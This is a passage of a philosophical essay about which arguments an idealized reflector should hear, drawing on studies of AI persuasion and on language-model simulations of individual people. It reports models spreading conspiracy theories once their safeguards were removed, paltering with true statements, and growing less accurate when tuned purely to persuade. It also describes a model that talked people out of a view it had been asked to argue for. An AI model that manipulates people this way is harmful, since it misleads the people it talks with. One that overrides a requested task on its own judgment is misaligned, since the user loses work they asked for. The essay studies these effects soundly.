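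On this account, the procedure must also meet whatever conditions people would endorse for separating "valid arguments" from "arguments that merely change our minds". The page does not list these conditions, but it covers one easy case. If a pill made Ana want to kill people, killing would not become right, because what is right for her depends on the mind she has now. This rules out pills, but a long argument also leaves her with a different mind, and the theory is supposed to allow arguments.

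### True content is not enough

Imagine a novel that makes no false claims about the world and contains no faulty reasoning, yet turns most people who finish it into egoists, who care only about their own interests. Ana learns this before opening it, and she would rather go on caring about other people. The book may be well-written brainwashing, or it may show more honestly than other novels how attractive it is to live for oneself. Ana would take the second view after reading it whichever was true, so we can't use her later opinion to decide whether her idealized reflector should read it.

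A bliss machine raises the same problem without any words. People who try it regularly come to think it is the best thing in life. It acts on them through the same kind of reward that makes people love travel, food or one another. Ana now cares about many things besides pleasure. Sobel's standard of an accurate picture seems to require that she try the machine, but she would probably come out wanting more, like the heroin user Yudkowsky imagined.

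We could ask the novel's readers factual questions, just as we could ask Ana how often stunning fails. If they now believe that nine in ten people would abandon a friend for money, and the true figure is far lower, the book has misled them, as a vivid clip can. But they could answer every factual question correctly and still be egoists.

### Filters that look at the method

One possible filter excludes anything that would have persuaded people whatever its content. It would exclude the spirals and an orator who can talk a crowd into anything. But it would also exclude the influence of a hometown, since people grow attached to the town they were born in, and most would have grown just as attached to a different one. Few of them would call this brainwashing. The filter would let the egoist novel through, because the novel persuades through its story.

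We could instead exclude methods that work equally well for the opposite conclusion. Experiments on conspiracy theories show what we would lose. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a language model then argued against the theory for three rounds over about eight minutes. On a 0 to 100 scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a comparison group in one experiment, and 12.3 points more in another. That was about a fifth of people's original belief, and the effect had not faded two months later.

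Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that *Science* issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show a reduction of about 20% in belief in conspiracy theories.

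*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) then tested the method in both directions. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. With the model's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false, so the conversations arguing against them mostly corrected people. A filter that excludes methods that work in both directions would exclude those conversations too.

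The result shows that being convinced is weak evidence of having heard the truth. Larger changes of mind were slightly better evidence. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory and in 7% of those who heard the case for one. If the groups were the same size, about 70% of the people who moved that far would have heard the model argue against the theory.

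A third possibility is to exclude persuasion that relies on falsehoods. Costello and colleagues tested this too by telling a model to use only accurate claims. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's main factual claims that a separate AI fact-checker rated false.

| Model | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
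|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the model's power to mislead by about 60% compared with the standard model, but reduced its power to correct by only about 15%. Part of the drop in its power to mislead came from the roughly 15% of conversations where it failed to promote a theory as instructed. In many of these, it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

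A rule against falsehoods is worth having, but even with one in place, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A poultry company could tell Ana that no study has ever found fear among the birds on its farms, which would be true if nobody had looked. The rule can also exclude too much. If a good argument contains an outdated figure, it would be better to correct the figure and check whether the argument still works than to discard the argument.

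### Filters that ask the person

We might ask whether the person would object if they knew how the persuasion worked. Ana would presumably object to the spirals, and to a company that told her about studies nobody had done. But people also object for bad reasons. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was instructed not to invent evidence and tried to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists on a question they had got wrong. People who saw the model as politically biased were harder to persuade, so some of them may have rejected sound arguments because of their source. Other people don't object when they should perhaps be wary. A smoker who pays a hypnotist knows roughly how the treatment works and is happy with it, though it gives her no reason to stop smoking.

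Alternatively, we could exclude whatever the person would have refused beforehand. This would spare Ana the novel, since she wants to go on caring about others. But it would also let a slaveholder refuse the memoir of someone who had escaped from slavery, and it wouldn't protect anyone curious enough to look at the spirals. Applied strictly, this filter will leave people with roughly the opinions they started with.

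As with the endorsement rule, the answer depends on when we ask Ana. Asking before she reads the novel protects her current opinions, while asking afterwards protects any changes the novel has made to them. LessWrong's appeal to the conditions that people would endorse has the same problem, because what people endorse depends on what they have already read.

One way to reduce the circularity is to keep a copy of Ana who has not read the novel and let her question the copies who have. They may be able to point to evidence she can judge for herself, such as how her own friends behaved when she needed money. If they can only tell her to read the book, she learns that it changes people but not whether it taught them anything. She might still dismiss something the other copies had understood, because she is judging them by her old opinions.

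We can test for that bias by imagining another novel, equally accurate, that turns egoists into people who care about strangers. If the Ana who has read neither book admits this one and bars the other, although both work in the same way, her filter only protects the view she already holds. To avoid this, she would have to admit both or neither. If she admits both, her reflector's values could depend on which book it read last, but barring both would rule out most good fiction.

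### Distrusting arguments that one can't evaluate

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a much blunter filter in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revisionist ancient history and found it obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them devastating, but the replies to the rebuttals seemed just as good. He got out of this cycle by reading other eccentric historians. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so some of the proofs had to be wrong.

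Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should believe the professors. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, he says, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true. By Bayes's rule, such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his odds. He thinks most people are right to refuse to be argued into strange beliefs, since otherwise any politician or swindler could do it.

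A law student commenting on the essay gives an example from research on eugenics. Nearly everyone involved, including most of the US Supreme Court, had what seemed to be very good arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student considers Butler wrong about almost everything else, but in this case he did better than his cleverer colleagues by refusing to be argued into it.

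But the argument against slavery also once sounded strange to many people. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who follow arguments to odd conclusions are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

His remedy is hard to apply to Ana, because there is no counterpart to the professors of archaeology. Philosophers disagree about animals, and the order in which they read cases affected their verdicts as much as it affected other people's. But she could copy the way he discovered his weakness. Suppose she reads four theories of moral standing, no two of which are compatible, each presented on its own by a skilled advocate, and finds three of them conclusive. At least two of those three verdicts must be mistaken. She would then know to give less weight to feeling convinced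 by the next theory, even before deciding which one is right.

### What makes an AI persuasive

An AI that assembled Ana's package would be a much better advocate than Velikovsky. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

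More persuasive conversations were also less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under the other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that choosing the model, training and instructions purely to persuade would move opinions by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4. The number of factual claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.1, and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to about 30%, so a conversation would contain six or seven false claims instead of about one.

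The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones. If so, making Ana's package accurate would not make it much less persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers when participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else,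 those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When it had to write short messages at a human pace, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

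Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people could hardly tell when an AI or human partner was making false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

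A conversation can change beliefs more than a list of facts, even when both are accurate. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run soon after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Talking with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory about the event by about 7 points. The alternative was a 15-item fact sheet, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, and on the reported figures it lowered belief by only about one point. The AI may have done better because it answered each person's own reasons, which would count as informing them. It may also have done better because people find it harder to disagree with someone who replies.

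### Letting an AI choose the arguments

If an AI chose Ana's arguments by how much they changed her mind, we should expect it to give her a large number of claims, many of them false, and she would probably enjoy it. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, participants rated the AI 6.2 out of 10 for telling them new things when it argued for the theory, and 5.1 when it argued against it. They also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger. So we couldn't safely check the AI by asking Ana what she thought of it or whether she felt she had learned something.

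It would be better if the AI never saw which way Ana was leaning. Its developers could instead reward it for the accuracy of each claim and for how well she could answer factual questions afterwards, including questions set by people who disagree with the argument. Those people would be the most likely to catch paltering, because they would ask how many studies had looked for fear in the birds.

The reflector also needs time to check the AI's claims. If each claim takes her five minutes, the 37 claims in one conversation would take more than three hours. With only 150 hours for the whole question, she would have time for about fifty such conversations and nothing else, so the AI should make fewer claims and let her choose which to examine.

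Developers could also build the filter into the model. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly obeyed and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. That is a good trait when the question is whether the moon landing happened, but it would be a bad one if Ana asked for the best case that we have duties only to beings who can make agreements, and the model talked her out of it because its developers found the view heartless. A model that would argue for any serious moral view without inventing facts about birds would suit her better. Its developers would still have to decide which disputes are about facts, and on a question such as whether hens can suffer, each side may think the other has the facts wrong.

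## Checking whether the inputs decided the conclusion

Before Ana starts reading, someone decides which facts, arguments and summaries she gets, in what form and order, and what to keep from her. Even if each decision was defensible, other defensible decisions might have led her to the opposite conclusion. We can check this by changing the decisions and repeating the reflection.

### Multiverse analysis

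Psychologists have a similar problem with data. Before analysing a survey, a researcher has to decide whose answers to exclude and how to group the rest. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong basis in theory. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers list the reasonable options at each step, build a data set for every consistent combination, and analyse them all.

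"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" reanalyzed two studies under many combinations of reasonable data-processing choices. In those studies, Kristina Durante and colleagues had reported that women's religious and political attitudes varied with their menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The choices included five ways of sorting women into high and low fertility and three ways of deciding who was single. The first study had 180 combinations, of which 120 were internally consistent. The published result on religiosity was statistically significant, but only 7 of the 120 versions produced a significant result, close to the 5% that chance alone would produce.

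In the second study, the result for social attitudes depended mostly on how researchers classified women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". The result was nearly always significant if these women counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. Steegen et al. suggest rewording the question to remove this ambiguity.

### A procedure for input packages

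Someone judging Ana's package can do much the same. They would first write down everything in the package, the order of the items, and the purpose of giving them to her. The purpose determines which alternative packages are defensible. If it is to correct false beliefs, a package with the wrong failure rate for stunning is not defensible, so it doesn't matter that that package would change her mind.

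The next step is to list the alternatives before anyone sees Ana's answers. Otherwise a curator could add a dozen variants that lead to the same answer as the original package and call the conclusion robust. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or omit options, and recommends collecting the options from many people. The farmer, the animal charity and some slaughterhouse workers could each propose changes to Ana's package.

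We then change one choice at a time, rerun the reflection and record how far her answer moves. With six choices and two options for each, this takes seven runs, while trying every combination would take 64. But changing one choice at a time can miss interactions between choices, like the one between the two arguments in the worked example of reflective equilibrium. So we should also try the influential choices in combination, along with a few combinations picked at random.

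Two extra runs help us interpret the rest. One repeats the original package to show how much Ana's answer varies when the inputs stay the same. The other changes something that ought to matter, such as raising the failure rate for stunning from one bird in a hundred to fifty in a hundred. If her answer doesn't change in the second run, she is probably not responding to the material, and we can learn very little from her steady answers in the other runs.

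### Two curators and two orders

In this invented example, curators A and B each prepare a package for Ana, who reads each package in two orders. The table shows her final credence that buying factory-farmed chicken is permissible.

| | First order | Second order | Change from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curator A | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Curator B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Change from curator | 0.28 | 0.28 | |

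Changing the order of the items moves the reflector's answer by 0.04, while changing the curator moves it by 0.28. She thinks buying chicken is probably wrong after both of curator A's orders and probably permissible after both of curator B's. The choice of curator largely decided her answer, and shuffling the items would not have revealed this, because each curator's two orders give similar results.

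This doesn't show that either curator did anything wrong. If B left out something important, Ana ought to reach a different conclusion when she reads A's package. The next step is to look for an omitted item that explains the gap. To see how strong that item would have to be, we can convert Ana's credences to odds, which are a little over three times higher with B than with A in both orders. The earlier argument that her purchase pays for severe suffering had a strength of 1/3, so leaving out one argument like that could account for almost the whole gap.

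To find the item, we can list everything that appears in only one package, add each item to the other, and rerun the reflection. Suppose A included the painkiller experiment with lame chickens, but B did not. If adding it to B's package lowers Ana's average credence from 0.60 to 0.38, the experiment accounts for 0.22 of the 0.28 difference. We should also remove it from A's package and rerun the reflection, since an item's effect can depend on what else is in the package. Then we can ask B why it was missing. If B overlooked it, it belongs in both packages. If B has a reason to doubt the experiment, both packages should include the experiment and the reason.

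Sometimes no single item will explain the gap. The curators might have included the same material but given each view a different amount of space. If neither choice is clearly better, we should report both answers, 0.32 with A and 0.60 with B, and describe how the packages differ. Steegen et al. think averaging the results is a reasonable first step when all the options seem plausible. But here the average would be 0.46, which suggests that Ana is close to undecided, and it would fall to about 0.41 if we hired a third curator who worked like A. When no strong argument favours one option, Steegen et al. recommend reserving judgment.

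### Using language models to stand in for Ana

Ana can't do these reruns herself, because she would read B's package already knowing what was in A's. Researchers have begun to simulate particular people by giving a large language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person had a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer and answered surveys, and the current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate them. The model predicted their answers to General Social Survey questions that it had not seen them answer. It matched 60.4% of their answers when it knew only their demographic characteristics, and 72.8% when it had both the interview and the survey answers. Giving everyone the most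 common answer would have matched 59.3%. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

Published accuracy figures often look higher than the rate of agreement because researchers divide that rate by people's consistency with themselves. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the often-quoted 85% from an earlier version of this study is such a ratio. The newer result would be about 92% on the same scale, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. It is more informative to say that the interviews and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between that 75% and people's own consistency, which is 100% on this scale.

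Simulations have done worse on unfamiliar questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", simulations given each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In the original tests, the twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). Peng and colleagues then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes such as whether someone would share an article. They scored how close each twin's answer was to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

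The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the same problem when they used only demographic information, but not when they used interviews and surveys together. Their better results may be due to a newer model, to the interviews, or to testing the model on the kind of survey question it already had answers to. Asking what Ana would think after reading two new packages is probably closer to the new studies by Peng and colleagues.

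Other work suggests that simulations represent groups better than individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found that giving a model people's survey histories helped it match the overall distribution of answers, but its predictions for individuals remained limited. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual, because a model can achieve it by staying close to typical answers.

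### Simulated responses to new information

For reruns of Ana's reflection, it matters most whether a simulation changes its answer when the person would. Park and colleagues had people and their simulations take part in the same five experiments. Even simulations based on interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. If the same factor applied to Ana, a simulated gap of 0.28 between curators might correspond to a real one of about 0.06. But the simulations ranked the experiments well by size of effect, with a correlation of 0.92. Simulations might therefore correctly show that the curator is the more important choice, even if they greatly exaggerate the gap, though five experiments are too few to rely on.

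*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with a real deliberative poll held in South Korea in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers used records from 498 real respondents to create simulated participants, who read short summaries of both sides and then discussed the question in groups of six. The table shows the share of those choosing a side who favoured resuming construction, for the real panel and two of the six models.

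| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |

The real panel's views hardly changed, but reading the summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, and after the discussion all six had a majority for halting construction. The comparison is a little unfair, because the simulated participants had only five facts about each person, while the real panel had fuller materials and three days of deliberation. Still, someone using these models to judge the effect of the summaries would have concluded that it was powerful.

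Participants changed their positions about as much when they couldn't see what the others said, even though the discussions looked like genuine exchanges. In separate tests on other policy questions, about half of one model's participants switched sides, but far fewer did when the researchers added one line restating each participant's starting position. So a person testing Ana's package could make her simulated views look stable or unstable by including or omitting a reminder of her initial view.

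### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

Sampling a thousand orders, as suggested earlier, gives a precise estimate only of what the model would conclude. If 80% of the runs end in approval of buying chicken, but the real Ana would approve after half of all orders, more runs wouldn't correct the error, because they would all use the same model and the same picture of Ana.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) measured how large the difference can be. The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their minds. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then asked eight models to play the person who wrote the post and say whether each reply had changed their view.

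The study measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across three repeated runs, seven of the eight models agreed with themselves at between 0.74 and 0.90. Different models agreed with one another at between 0.19 and 0.55, and with the people who wrote the posts at only 0.08 to 0.18. The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about half for a coin toss.

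Agreement between models is a poor substitute for evidence about the person. The models had no information about the people beyond their posts, so a model that knew Ana well might do better. But the models also made systematic errors. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. A simulated Ana might similarly underrate arguments she had never thought of, and including such arguments is often the main reason for giving her a wider package.

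The simulation's instructions also affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted that a reply had changed the poster's mind in 38% of all cases when it played the poster. When it instead predicted the poster's reaction as an observer, that error fell to 9%, but its rate of missing real changes of mind rose from 8% to 38%. Anyone who uses a simulation should vary its instructions too.

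### Checking the simulation against people

Before relying on a simulated Ana, we can test the simulation against the real Ana. The model predicts how ten arguments will change her credence, and she then reads them. We compare the accuracy of its predictions with that of the same model given no information about her. If the information about Ana doesn't improve the predictions, the reruns simulate a generic reader. We should also ask her the same questions two weeks apart without giving her anything new. If her answers differ by 0.05, an order effect of 0.04 is too small to worry about.

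Even a poor simulation can help us find items worth testing on people. If adding the painkiller experiment changes the simulated Ana's conclusion a lot, the experiment is worth testing. But if nothing changes her conclusion, we can't infer that nothing would change the real Ana's.

We could recruit people who begin with judgments like Ana's and randomly give them A's package or B's. If their final credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, about 13 people per package would usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.28. Detecting an order effect of 0.04 would take about 600 people per order. As in the earlier experiments on real people, the results would be group averages.
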